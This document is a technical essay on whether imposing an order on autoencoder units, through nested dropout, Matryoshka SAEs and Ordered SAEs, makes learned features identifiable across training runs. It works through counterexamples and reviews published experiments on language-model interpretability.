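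Finding the principal components of a linear autoencoder doesn't require any of these methods, because decomposing its small code gives them in one step. The linear case is useful because the right units are known, so we can see that a model with a nearly perfect loss may still have the wrong units.

### Components with nearly equal variance

Nesting can only tell two components apart by their variances, so it works poorly when these are close. Suppose two components with variances $v_1 > v_2$ are uncorrelated, but in a finite sample their covariance happens to be $\delta$ instead of zero. The principal axes of the sample are then turned by an angle $\theta$, where

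$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\delta}{v_1 - v_2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the axes turn by only 3 degrees if the variances differ by 1, but by 32 degrees if they differ by 0.05. An error of $\delta = 0.05$ is typical with 400 samples of two independent components whose variances are near 1. With the smaller gap, reducing the typical angle to 3 degrees would take about 160,000 samples, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

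The axes of two models trained on separate samples could turn by 32 degrees in opposite directions. The cosine between the models' first atoms would then be 0.45, too low to count as a match at a cut-off of 0.7. But the plane spanned by the two components would hardly differ between the models if the third variance is much smaller. The losses would hardly differ either, since turning the axes by $\theta$ raises the first prefix loss by $(v_1 - v_2)\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.014 here.

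For the same reason, nearly equal variances slow down training. The gap between neighbouring variances appears in the denominator of the bound for nested dropout. Bao and colleagues show that the speed of the rotation-augmented gradient near the optimum also depends on the smallest gap. More data would reduce the sampling error but would not make the loss surface less flat.

If two components have exactly equal variances, more data won't help separate them, and the method must use something other than variance. Kanavati and colleagues use the shape of the components' distributions. Their method, σ-PCA, scales each component to a variance of 1, passes it through a squashing function such as $a\tanh(z/a)$, and scales it back before the decoder reconstructs the input. The squashing distorts a component by an amount that depends on its distribution, so mixing two components of equal variance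 now changes the loss. This fails for Gaussian components, because when their variances are equal, rotating their joint distribution leaves it unchanged.

In one test, a random rotation mixed a sine wave, a square wave and a sawtooth, the last two with equal variance. Linear PCA recovered only the sine wave and left the other two mixed, while σ-PCA recovered all three up to sign. The recovered signals can then be ordered by variance, but those with equal variance can still swap places.

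In another test, the three signals had distinct variances but entered the data along directions that were not perpendicular. Neither linear PCA nor σ-PCA recovered the signals, because both can only return perpendicular directions. If the variances along the principal directions were distinct, every nested linear autoencoder would learn the same units, up to sign and scale, but on data like these the units would still be mixtures of the original signals.

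## Does ordering still fix the units of a deep autoencoder?

The proof that nesting turns a linear autoencoder's units into principal components relies on two facts, neither of which holds in general for deep networks. The first is that one set of directions minimises every prefix loss at once. The second is that each unit adds its own fixed direction to the reconstruction, so subtracting the reconstructions of neighbouring prefixes isolates a single unit's contribution.

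### Where the linear proof breaks down

A deep decoder reconstructs the input from the first $b$ units as $g(z_1, \dots, z_b, 0, \dots, 0)$, which is usually not a sum of one contribution per unit. Suppose unit 1 distinguishes handwritten 1s from 2s and unit 2 controls the slant. Changing the slant affects different pixels in a 1 than in a 2, so no single atom describes the effect of unit 2. *Principal Decomposition with Nested Submanifolds* (2025), which fits a nested series of curved surfaces to data, notes that nonlinear residuals are harder to interpret geometrically than those of PCA.

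The first prefix loss may not have a minimum. With one unit, the decoder traces a curve through the data space. If the data fill a square with sides of length 1, a straight line through the middle leaves a squared error of $1/12$, or about 0.083. A curve that runs back and forth across the square in ten passes leaves about 0.0008, and more passes reduce the error further. The best curve therefore depends on how sharply the networks can bend it. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *PCAE* that nonlinear counterparts of principal components may not exist or may not be unique.

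Even when each prefix has a best solution, the best solution for a shorter prefix may not be contained in the best solution for a longer one. Pennec (2016), in *Barycentric Subspace Analysis on Manifolds*, discusses this problem for data on curved spaces, where one can optimise each subspace separately but not the whole sequence consistently. For example, if the data are spread evenly around the equator of a sphere, the best great circle is the equator, but the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, measured along the surface, is a pole, which is not on the equator.

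In an autoencoder, a conflict of this kind can make the full code worse. Suppose the data take the values 0, 1, 2 and 10 equally often, the two hidden units are binary, and each prefix has its own decoder. Two bits can distinguish all four values, so a standard autoencoder reaches an error of zero. But its first bit then has to split the values two and two, and the best such split puts 2 together with 10:

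| First bit separates | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Nested objective, both prefixes equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 from 2, 10 | 8.125 | 0 | 4.06 |
| 0, 1, 2 from 10 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.31 |

The second code scores better on the nested objective, even though it can't distinguish all the values. So the theorem that nesting never worsens the full code's reconstruction doesn't carry over to nonlinear codes.

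### What the prefix losses leave undetermined

Suppose that training succeeds anyway and minimises the nested objective. We can still replace the units by

$$z_b' = h_b(z_1, \dots, z_b), \qquad b = 1, \dots, k,$$

if each $h_b$ meets two conditions. It must be invertible as a function of $z_b$ when the earlier units are held fixed, and it must keep zero at zero, so that $h_b(z_1, \dots, z_{b-1}, 0) = 0$.

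The new decoder first recovers $z_1$ from $z_1'$, then $z_2$ from $z_2'$ and $z_1$, and so on, before applying the old decoder. Because zero stays at zero, the recovery step converts $(z_1', \dots, z_b', 0, \dots, 0)$ back into $(z_1, \dots, z_b, 0, \dots, 0)$. Every prefix therefore gives the same reconstruction as before, and every prefix loss is unchanged. This only requires networks flexible enough to compute the $h_b$ and their inverses.

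In a linear autoencoder, $h_b$ is a weighted sum of the first $b$ units. Since $h_b$ must be zero whenever $z_b$ is zero, the weights on the earlier units must be zero, and only the scale of each unit is left undetermined, as in the linear theorem. A nonlinear $h_b$ can meet this requirement and still depend on earlier units, as $z_2e^{z_1}$ does. If each prefix has its own decoder, the requirement no longer applies, and even a linear unit can include multiples of earlier ones. The code $(x_1,\ x_1 + x_2)$ is then as good as $(x_1,\ x_2)$.

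Now take

$$z_1' = z_1, \qquad z_2' = \begin{cases} -z_2 & \text{if } z_1 > 0,\\ \phantom{-}z_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example with digits, let $z_1$ be positive for twos and negative for ones, and let $z_2$ be positive when the digit leans right. After the change, a positive value of the second unit still means that a 1 leans right, but now means that a 2 leans left. The order of the units and the information in each prefix are unchanged. If ones and twos contribute equally to the variance of $z_2$ and its mean is zero, the old and new second units have a correlation of zero. Under matching, the unit would then count as not having recurred.

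A continuous network can't make this sudden flip if inputs are spread continuously across $z_1 = 0$, but it can if there is a gap between the two groups. It can compute $z_2e^{z_1}$ even without a gap.

If every prefix is determined up to an invertible map, the only changes that remain are those where each new unit $b$ is a function of the first $b$ old units and is invertible in $z_b$ when the earlier units are held fixed. So even in this favourable case, ordering fixes the information in each prefix but not the meaning of each later unit.

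### Why independence is not enough

Requiring the units to be statistically independent does not necessarily remove the remaining freedom. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and $z_2$ is symmetric around zero, the flipped units are also independent and have the same distributions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) has a similar problem. It assumes that independent sources $s$ produced the data through some function, $x = f(s)$, and tries to recover them. If $f$ is linear and the sources are non-Gaussian, the sources are determined up to order and scale. If $f$ can be any smooth invertible function, they are not, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. From two variables it forms

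$$u = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

For example, if $x_1$ is a person's height and $x_2$ their weight, $u$ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. But we could equally start with weight and use the height percentile, or start with any mixture of the two. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the construction gives independent components even if the original sources were not independent.

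Imposing an order might determine whether height or weight comes first, since one of them may reconstruct the data better on its own, but it would not show that either was a true source.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) made a related argument about methods that try to give each underlying factor its own unit. They proved that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. The original and the mixed factors can therefore generate exactly the same data, so no method can identify the true factors from the data alone. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary models, and that real data may have structure that a method can exploit.

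They also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 seeds for each setting. They found that seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

### Extra information that helps

Later work recovers the sources by using more information than unordered, independent samples provide. In a time series, independent sources must be independent at every time lag, which adds many constraints. If each source also depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian, the sources are determined up to their order and an increasing or decreasing function applied to each.

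Another approach uses an observed auxiliary variable, such as the segment of a recording or the subject of an experiment, that changes the distributions of the sources. In the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, subtracting the log-density of the data in one segment from that in another cancels the terms that describe how $f$ stretches space, because $f$ is the same in both. With enough segments that differ enough, the remaining terms determine certain functions of the individual sources. In the simplest models these functions are squares, so even the sign of a source cannot be recovered.

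*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts $f$ instead of using an auxiliary variable, and recovers the sources up to order and an invertible function of each. *DSReg* (2026) uses pairs of related observations to recover sources up to order and sign. It builds on an earlier result that aligning the codes of each pair and making them Gaussian still leaves a rotation undetermined. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), nonlinear ICA remains generally unidentifiable without additional structure.

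Fixing the distribution of the code helps more for ordered codes than it does in general. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) prove in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that a change of the code leaves the data distribution the same exactly when the resulting decoder and code distribution are both permitted. In one of their examples, each decoder output depends only on the units up to its own position and increases with the unit at that position. The code is then unique for any fixed code distribution.

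The same reasoning applies to the functions $h_b$ if they are continuous and the units must be independent and standard normal. The only continuous invertible functions that preserve a standard normal distribution are $z$ and $-z$, so $h_b$ can only flip the sign of unit $b$, and whether it does may depend on the earlier units. If the code fills the whole space, the sign must be the same everywhere because $h_b$ is continuous. This leaves one free sign per unit, as in PCA, but again only if every prefix is already determined up to an invertible map.

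### Nested dropout in deep networks

Rippel and colleagues used their deep experiments to test whether ordered codes are useful. They trained an autoencoder with a 512-bit code on 79 million small colour images and arranged the codes in a binary tree. To find images similar to a given one, they followed its code down the tree one bit at a time until few enough images remained. They estimated that narrowing 79 million images to 32 takes about 29 bits, assuming the bits are independent. In a collection of a million images with 2,048-bit codes, a search took 200 microseconds on average, 15,000 times faster than comparing the code with every other.

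This is good evidence that the early bits capture broad similarities between images. But it can't show whether individual bits have a stable meaning, because the search depends only on how many leading bits two images share. If we flipped bit 20 for some settings of the first 19 bits, any two images that shared their first 20 bits would still share them.

For compression, Rippel and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. The reconstructions improved steadily as the code grew from 16 to 1,024 bits (an original image takes 24,576 bits). Neither experiment compared the units of separately trained networks.

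*Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026) suggests that modern networks can learn ordered codes with little loss in performance. In a model that turns images into sequences of discrete symbols, raising the rate of nested dropout from 0% to 50% did not significantly reduce reconstruction quality, and images generated from the ordered codes were better.

### Ordered normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns each input into a code of the same dimension, usually with independent standard normal units. Training maximises the likelihood of the data, which one can compute exactly because the network is invertible. The likelihood doesn't determine the units, since any rotation of a standard normal code has the same distribution.

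Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, added a nested reconstruction error to this objective. To reconstruct an input from the first $b$ units, they set the others to zero and run the network backwards. They first tested linear flows on three-dimensional Gaussian data with variances 1, 0.1 and 0.01. In one version, nested dropout reduced the error from 0.321 to 0.037 with one unit and from 0.240 to 0.003 with two. All ten initialisations reached these lower errors, which match PCA's, with no loss of likelihood. A second version contained a random reordering of the coordinates that training could not change. Its two-unit error averaged 0.008 and varied between runs, so the network's design affected how well the units lined up with the principal components.

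On 1,024-dimensional images of clothing, nested dropout greatly improved reconstructions from fewer than 250 units but made the log-likelihood about 4% worse. The size of this trade-off is uncertain. Bekasov and Murray also trained four variants, varying the weight of the reconstruction error and the distribution of $b$. They were surprised that all four had a better likelihood than their first ordered model. One was no worse than the standard flow. They suggest that the differences may partly reflect variation between runs. They did not test whether the units of the image models recur.

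### Ordered autoencoders in 2026

Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks*. Their autoencoder, ODIN, sums all the prefix losses and penalises correlations between units. They prove that it recovers the principal components in the linear case, but have no such theorem for nonlinear networks.

ODIN was trained ten times on handwritten ones and twos, with seven hidden units. The runs were compared using each unit's mode, a picture made by summing the images, each weighted by the unit's activation on it. Between any two runs, the modes of units in the same position had a similarity above 0.999, ignoring sign. Standard autoencoders showed no consistent pattern.

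This is evidence against flips like the one above, which would usually change the mode. A flip should be easy on this dataset, because unit 1 separates the two digits almost perfectly. Perhaps training favours simpler encoders that treat both digits alike. But similar modes don't guarantee similar activations, because modes capture only linear relationships. For example, if a unit contributes linearly to the images and independently of the others, cubing its activations doesn't change the direction of its mode.

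Schreiber and colleagues also trained ODIN on 144,000 light spectra from a diamond sensor, recorded as it warmed from 243 to 343 kelvin. In all ten runs, unit 1 followed the overall brightness and unit 2 the temperature. But these positions depended on how the data were prepared. When they subtracted each spectrum's mean before training, temperature moved to unit 1.

Zhan and colleagues avoid prefix losses, partly because these are slow to compute with a deep decoder, which must reconstruct the data separately for each prefix. With 64 units, computing all the losses took 204 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 9 seconds for their own method, PCAE. PCAE requires distances between codes to match distances measured along the surface on which the data lie, and penalises variance more in later units.

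In principle, this removes the freedom described above. If the surface can be flattened without stretching, two codes that preserve its distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The unequal penalties then select the principal axes of the flattened data, up to sign, if the variances along those axes are distinct. But a sphere can't be flattened in this way, and PCAE preserves distances only approximately.

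In tests on two sets of artificial images with four and five varying factors, PCAE found the right number of dimensions in every run, while an autoencoder with prefix losses averaged 7.4 and 6.2 dimensions. Zhan and colleagues did not compare individual units between runs. According to *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026), there is also still only limited theory on whether the solutions of nonlinear autoencoders converge as the amount of data grows.

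## Does an imposed order make sparse autoencoder features well-defined?

A sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder, so each unit adds a multiple of its own atom to the reconstruction. Subtracting the reconstruction from the first k − 1 units from the reconstruction from the first k therefore gives unit k's contribution. In this respect, a sparse autoencoder is more like a linear autoencoder than a deep one. But limiting the number of active units brings back the other problem with deep autoencoders, which is that the best dictionary for a short prefix need not be part of the best dictionary for the whole code.

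An imposed order also has less ambiguity to remove in sparse autoencoders. Sparsity already rules out general mixing of the features, and matching features between two runs removes any differences in their order. An imposed order therefore makes features better defined only if the nested objective also selects among dictionaries that differ in more than their order.

### A few nested groups

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, applied nesting to SAEs to prevent feature absorption, not to make training runs agree. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, minimises the sum of a few prefix losses:

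$$\sum_{b\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_b\|^2, \qquad M=\{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_b$ is the reconstruction from the first $b$ units. A further term keeps units from dying. The model selects the active units once, from the full code, and each prefix leaves out the active units that come after it.

To see why this works against absorption, take a parent feature and a child feature with perpendicular atoms and strength 1. With absorption, the parent's unit is off whenever the child is present. If the child's unit is in a later group, the early prefix reconstructs nothing on those inputs and has a squared error of 2. Keeping the parent's unit on reduces the error to 1. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 units had a unit for female words that did not respond to "Lily", which had its own unit. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units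 also learned a unit for "Lily", but it kept a general unit for female words without such gaps.

Bussmann and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs. With an average of 40 active units, the absorption rate on a first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs needed one unit per letter instead of three. They explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. They were also better at isolating single concepts, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, whereas those of other designs often got worse.

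According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the later Gemma Scope 2 collection of SAEs also uses a Matryoshka loss. The collection covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Tests on data with known features give mixed evidence on whether Matryoshka SAE units are closer to the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional data from 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 units. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although they explained relatively little of the variance. Their units detected those features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, compared with 0.97 for supervised classifiers. However, Matryoshka SAEs were among the types that recovered few of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data.

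*SynthSAEBench* compares each unit with the true feature closest to it, while Korznikov and colleagues count how many of the true features at least one unit recovers. Their features were also independent, so nesting had no absorption to prevent.

A Matryoshka SAE orders its groups of units but not the units within each group, so reordering units within a group leaves every prefix loss unchanged. The 65,536 units have about $10^{287{,}000}$ possible orders, and about $10^{252{,}000}$ of them remain equivalent. These reorderings only relabel the units, but the loss also can't distinguish rival sets of features within a group, except by sparsity, which an ordinary SAE also has. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

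When Bussmann and colleagues increased the number of groups from five to ten, absorption fell slightly, but reconstruction and automated interpretability scores became markedly worse. With three groups, absorption rose and reconstruction improved. Drawing the group sizes at random during training made little difference.

### Every prefix in the loss

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, took the idea to its limit. Their Ordered SAE treats every unit as a group of its own, as in the nested dropout of Rippel and colleagues. If $p_b$ is the weight of prefix $b$ and at most $m$ of the $K$ units may be active, the objective is

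$$\sum_{b=1}^{K} p_b\,L_b, \qquad L_b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|x_i-D\Lambda_b\,\mathrm{Top}_m(z_i)\bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries of the code and $\Lambda_b$ sets everything after position $b$ to zero. Swapping two units now generally changes the loss.

Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare dictionaries. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms. Orderedness is the rank correlation between the positions of the matched atoms, so it is 1 if both dictionaries have them in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Only stability measures how well the features themselves agree. Orderedness counts every matched pair, including pairs whose atoms have low cosine similarity.

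### The recovery theorem

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem. Suppose that a true dictionary $D^*$ with atoms of length 1 generated the data exactly, from non-negative codes with at most $m$ active units. Suppose further that its spark exceeds $2m$, so that no input has two such codes, and that its atoms are numbered from the most to the least frequently active. The theorem says that every global minimum of the nested objective then recovers the true atoms in this order, along with the true codes. (The data must also be varied enough to determine the dictionary.)

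Wang and colleagues first argue, in a lemma, that any minimum of the nested objective also minimises the loss $L_K$ of the full code, so it reconstructs the data perfectly. The uniqueness results for sparse coding then give the true atoms up to order, and the frequencies are meant to determine the order. For linear autoencoders, the corresponding lemma follows from Eckart and Young's theorem, but Wang and colleagues need a different argument here, and theirs has a gap.

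They suppose that some minimum leaves a residual $r_i$ on at least one input, and then turn the last atom slightly. No shorter prefix contains that atom, so only $L_K$ changes. Whether it can fall depends on the vector

$$v=\sum_i y_{K,i}\,r_i ,$$

where $y_{K,i}$ is the activation of the last unit on input $i$. If $v$ has a component at right angles to the last atom, turning the atom in that direction lowers the loss, which contradicts the assumption that it was minimal.

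Contrary to the proof, $v$ can be zero even when neither the residuals nor the activations are all zero. If the last unit is active only on inputs that the model reconstructs perfectly, every term of the sum is zero. At a minimum of the loss, the last atom already points in the best direction given everything else, so the component that the proof relies on has to be zero. The argument therefore shows only that the last atom is well chosen, not that there is no residual.

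The proof has a separate case for a last unit that is never active. The argument there is that removing the unit would lower the loss, but the loss would not change, because the unit contributes nothing.

### A merged atom

A small example shows that the lemma itself is false. Suppose there are two true atoms of length 1 at an angle of 40 degrees. The input is the first atom in 51% of cases and the second in 49%. The SAE has two units, and only one may be active at a time. All the conditions of the theorem hold, and the full loss alone determines both atoms.

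With the true dictionary, the first prefix contributes nothing to reconstructing the 49% of inputs that use the second unit, so its error on each of them is 1. A single atom about halfway between the two true atoms would instead be about 20 degrees from every input, leaving a squared error of $\sin^2 20^\circ\approx 0.117$ and the second unit unused.

| Dictionary | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Nested objective |
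|---|---|---|---|
| The two true atoms, more frequent one first | 0.49 | 0 | $0.49\,p_1$ |
| One merged atom, second unit idle | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

Merging gives a lower loss than the true dictionary if $p_1$ is above about 0.24. If both prefixes have weight ½, the true dictionary has a loss of 0.245, more than twice that of the merged atom. No other dictionary does better, because each input has to use one unit or the other. Putting the rarer atom first gives a loss of $0.51\,p_1$, and leaving the first unit idle gives an even higher loss. So above the threshold, the only global minimum has one atom that matches neither feature and another that can point anywhere.

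If the atoms are perpendicular, the lowest error a single atom can achieve is 0.49, so the true dictionary is optimal for every $p_1$ below 1. For two equally frequent atoms at an intermediate angle $\varphi$, the threshold on $p_1$ is $1-\cos\varphi$.

Merging can still lower the loss even if a larger dictionary gives the first prefix very little weight, because the effect depends on the combined weight of all the prefixes that contain the earlier atom but not the later one. Let $q_b$ be the total weight of the prefixes that contain unit $b$, and suppose again that each input uses one atom. Moving the inputs of atom $j$ to an earlier unit $i$ then lowers the loss if $q_j/q_i<\cos\varphi$ when the two atoms are equally frequent, and if $q_j/q_i<\cos^2\varphi$ when the later one is much rarer. For example, if all prefixes of a 100-unit dictionary have equal weight, merging a rare atom into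 the first one, 40 degrees away, lowers the loss if the rare atom is at position 43 or later.

Letting each prefix choose its own active units wouldn't help. In the two-atom example, the first prefix could then use its atom for all inputs. Turning that atom slightly towards the second would reduce $L_1$ in proportion to the angle but increase $L_2$ only in proportion to the square of the angle, so the atom would tilt for any positive $p_1$.

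### The order and the choice of units

The second step of the proof also has a problem, even for perpendicular atoms. It assumes that the nested objective puts the most frequent atoms first, but the objective orders them by how much squared error they remove. Suppose one atom occurs in 60% of inputs with strength 1, and the other occurs in the remaining 40% with strength 2. The first removes an average squared error of 0.6 and the second removes $0.4\times 4=1.6$, so the rarer atom comes first. In the synthetic data that Wang and colleagues used, all features had the same distribution of strengths, so ordering by frequency and ordering by error removed gave the same result.

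Nesting can also select a unique set of units that reconstructs the data perfectly and is still wrong. Take the earlier example of colours and shapes, with four perpendicular directions of length 1, four atoms, at most two active units and all combinations equally likely. Let the codes have either sign, and let there be no offset. A dictionary of colours and shapes and a dictionary of combinations have the same prefix losses, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so nesting does not decide between them. But there is a third dictionary:

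- the sum of all four directions, which is active on every input;
- red square minus blue circle;
- red circle minus blue square.

After we scale these atoms to length 1, the first unit always has the value 1. The second is $+1$ for a red square and $-1$ for a blue circle, and the third takes the same two values for the other two combinations. Two active units reconstruct every input exactly, and the prefix losses are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. No linear code can do better at any length, by Eckart and Young's theorem. The limit of two active units determines the second and third atoms except for their order and signs. Separate runs that reach the optimum would therefore agree on all the features except the idle fourth unit, but these features would be those of PCA, with no unit for red or for a single combination.

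### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same kind of mixing in trained SAEs. If an SAE has fewer units than there are features, and the features are correlated, a unit for one feature can reduce the reconstruction error by including part of another, which they call hedging. This happens because one feature's presence carries information about the other's. It can happen even when the two features are perpendicular, whereas the mixing in the previous example came from the small angle between the features there.

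Their simplest case has one unit and two perpendicular features. The parent occurs in 25% of inputs, and the child occurs in a fifth of those and nowhere else. If the atom is the parent alone, the average squared error is 0.05, because the child is always missing. If we turn the atom towards the child by an angle $\theta$ and use the same direction for encoding, the error becomes

$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

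This reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees, where the child's share of the atom is 0.24 times the parent's. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained learned a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixture doesn't activate the unit any more often.

When the two features tended to exclude each other, the unit included a negative amount of the second feature. When they were independent, the unit was correct, although the decoder's offset included some of the second feature. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a high enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing. An SAE with two units learned the correlated features correctly in either case, so the mixing came from having one unit too few.

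To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms shifted along the new atoms' directions, compared with random directions. The shift was largest in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 units or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. In one case, they added a single unit, which learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new unit's direction belonged to a unit for the "rel" attribute, which such links contain.

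Each early prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. *HiPACE* reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. In its model, a single-unit first prefix learns the parent feature only under an additional assumption, such as centred data, because the average input also contains the children. *SAE++* (2026) proves, for an idealised linear version of the Matryoshka SAE, that a wrong early atom can add more to the total error than it would in separate dictionaries, because every later prefix reuses it.

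As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the prefix losses different weights. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder weights, whereas hedging adds it, so the two errors can cancel. In a test with one parent and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 on the first prefix, relative to the full code, gave an almost perfect result. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise, 0.17, left a little hedging of the most frequent child and a little absorption of the rarest.

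They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested groups and ten seeds per setting. Each group's weight was a constant factor times the weight of the next larger group. A factor of about 0.75 gave better results than equal weights on several measures, including how well single units detect concepts, and absorption stayed low. Results on one measure of concept removal were better with higher factors, and they could not explain why.

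Bussmann and colleagues had tried weights proportional to the number of units that each group adds, which roughly halves the weight at each step. They found more absorption than with equal weights and recommended equal weights. The two results are compatible if the best factor lies between a half and one.

Hedging depends on the statistics of the data, so two training runs with the same settings can hedge in the same way. Their early units will then match even though they are mixtures. The mixture also depends on the group sizes and weights, so two teams that chose these differently could each get consistent units from run to run but find that their units differ from the other team's.

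### Experiments with the Ordered SAE

Wang and colleagues first tested the Ordered SAE on synthetic data with 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions. Five atoms were active in each input, and their frequencies fell steeply from the first atom to the last. They trained each model with ten random seeds and used unit sweeping, which freezes the early units once they have converged. The table gives the averages; "fixed" and "random" describe the Matryoshka SAE's group sizes.

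| Model | Stability between seeds | Stability to the truth | Orderedness to the truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The Ordered SAE is clearly closest to the truth, but a typical atom is still about 35 degrees off. Its seeds agree with each other at close to $0.81^2\approx 0.66$, as expected if each run missed the true atoms in an unrelated direction. For the ordinary SAE, the same calculation gives 0.23, far below the measured 0.57. Matching raises the similarity of unrelated atoms somewhat, but the ordinary runs also seem to share some of their errors. So agreement between those runs was a poor guide to how well they had recovered the true features.

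The last column weakens the comparison. An ordinary SAE can represent any solution that an Ordered SAE can, so its lowest possible reconstruction error can't be higher. Its actual error was more than three times the Ordered SAE's, so training had not found its best solution. The order may have helped mainly by making training easier, which is useful but isn't what the theorem is about.

This result surprised Wang and colleagues too, so they ran a second test with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions and three active at a time. When the features were almost equally frequent, the Ordered SAE, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all scored about 0.9 on stability to the truth. The Ordered SAE had a higher reconstruction error than TopK, and its orderedness was about 0.5. So when the other models also recovered the atoms well, imposing an order mostly ordered the features without improving their recovery.

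The true features of a language model are unknown, so tests on language models can only compare runs with each other. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues trained nine seeds of each model with 4,096 units and compared all 36 pairs, at points in training where the models had similar losses. Orderedness was close to 0.8 for the Ordered SAE and around 0.5 for the fixed Matryoshka SAE. Within the Matryoshka SAE's first group of 128 units, orderedness was near zero, as expected for exchangeable units.

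Averaged over the whole dictionary, though, the Ordered SAE was less stable than both Matryoshka versions. Its early units were more stable, but stability fell sharply in later ones. Its average stability over the first n units dropped below that of the random Matryoshka SAE at some n between 1,024 and 2,048. Since this average includes all the earlier units, the individual units probably fell behind well before that point.

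They repeated the experiment on the smaller model Pythia-70M, with five seeds on each of two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. The Ordered SAE again had the most consistent order beyond the first 128 units. Its stability fell below that of the random Matryoshka SAE at about the same position, and the fixed Matryoshka SAE was more stable than the Ordered SAE. Both measures were 0.1–0.2 lower between SAEs trained on different collections.

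Wang and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes by inserting single units from SAEs with 65,536 units into SAEs of the same type with 4,096. They counted a unit as novel if it improved the reconstruction and as already represented if it made the reconstruction worse. The share of novel units was 34% for the Ordered SAE, 53% for the random Matryoshka SAE and 74% for BatchTopK. They conclude that the small Ordered SAE leaves fewer features out. But a poorly trained unit would also make the reconstruction worse, and a large Ordered SAE may have many such units near the end of the ordering.

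### Late units and shared seeds

Wang and colleagues suggest that the late units hardly change during training. When two Ordered SAEs started from the same seed but trained on different text collections, their orderedness over the full dictionary was nearly 1 and their stability was 0.8. With different seeds, both were much lower. When they compared trained models with their initial weights, the order of the atoms in the full dictionary had barely changed in the Ordered SAE but had changed considerably in the random Matryoshka SAE.

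The objective makes this likely. As in nested dropout, late units receive a weak training signal, which is even weaker if they are rarely active. Two runs with the same seed start each unit at the same atom. If neither run moves that atom much, matching pairs it with its copy in the other run, in the same position. Stability and orderedness are then both high, even though neither run has learned anything about the feature.

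Units that barely move from their starting points can explain both the stability of 0.8 with a shared seed and the low stability of late units across seeds. Suppose that two runs with the same seed each turn an atom by 27 degrees from its starting point, in unrelated directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the cosine between the two results is about $\cos^2 27^\circ\approx 0.8$. With different seeds, the two atoms would start almost perpendicular and stay that way.

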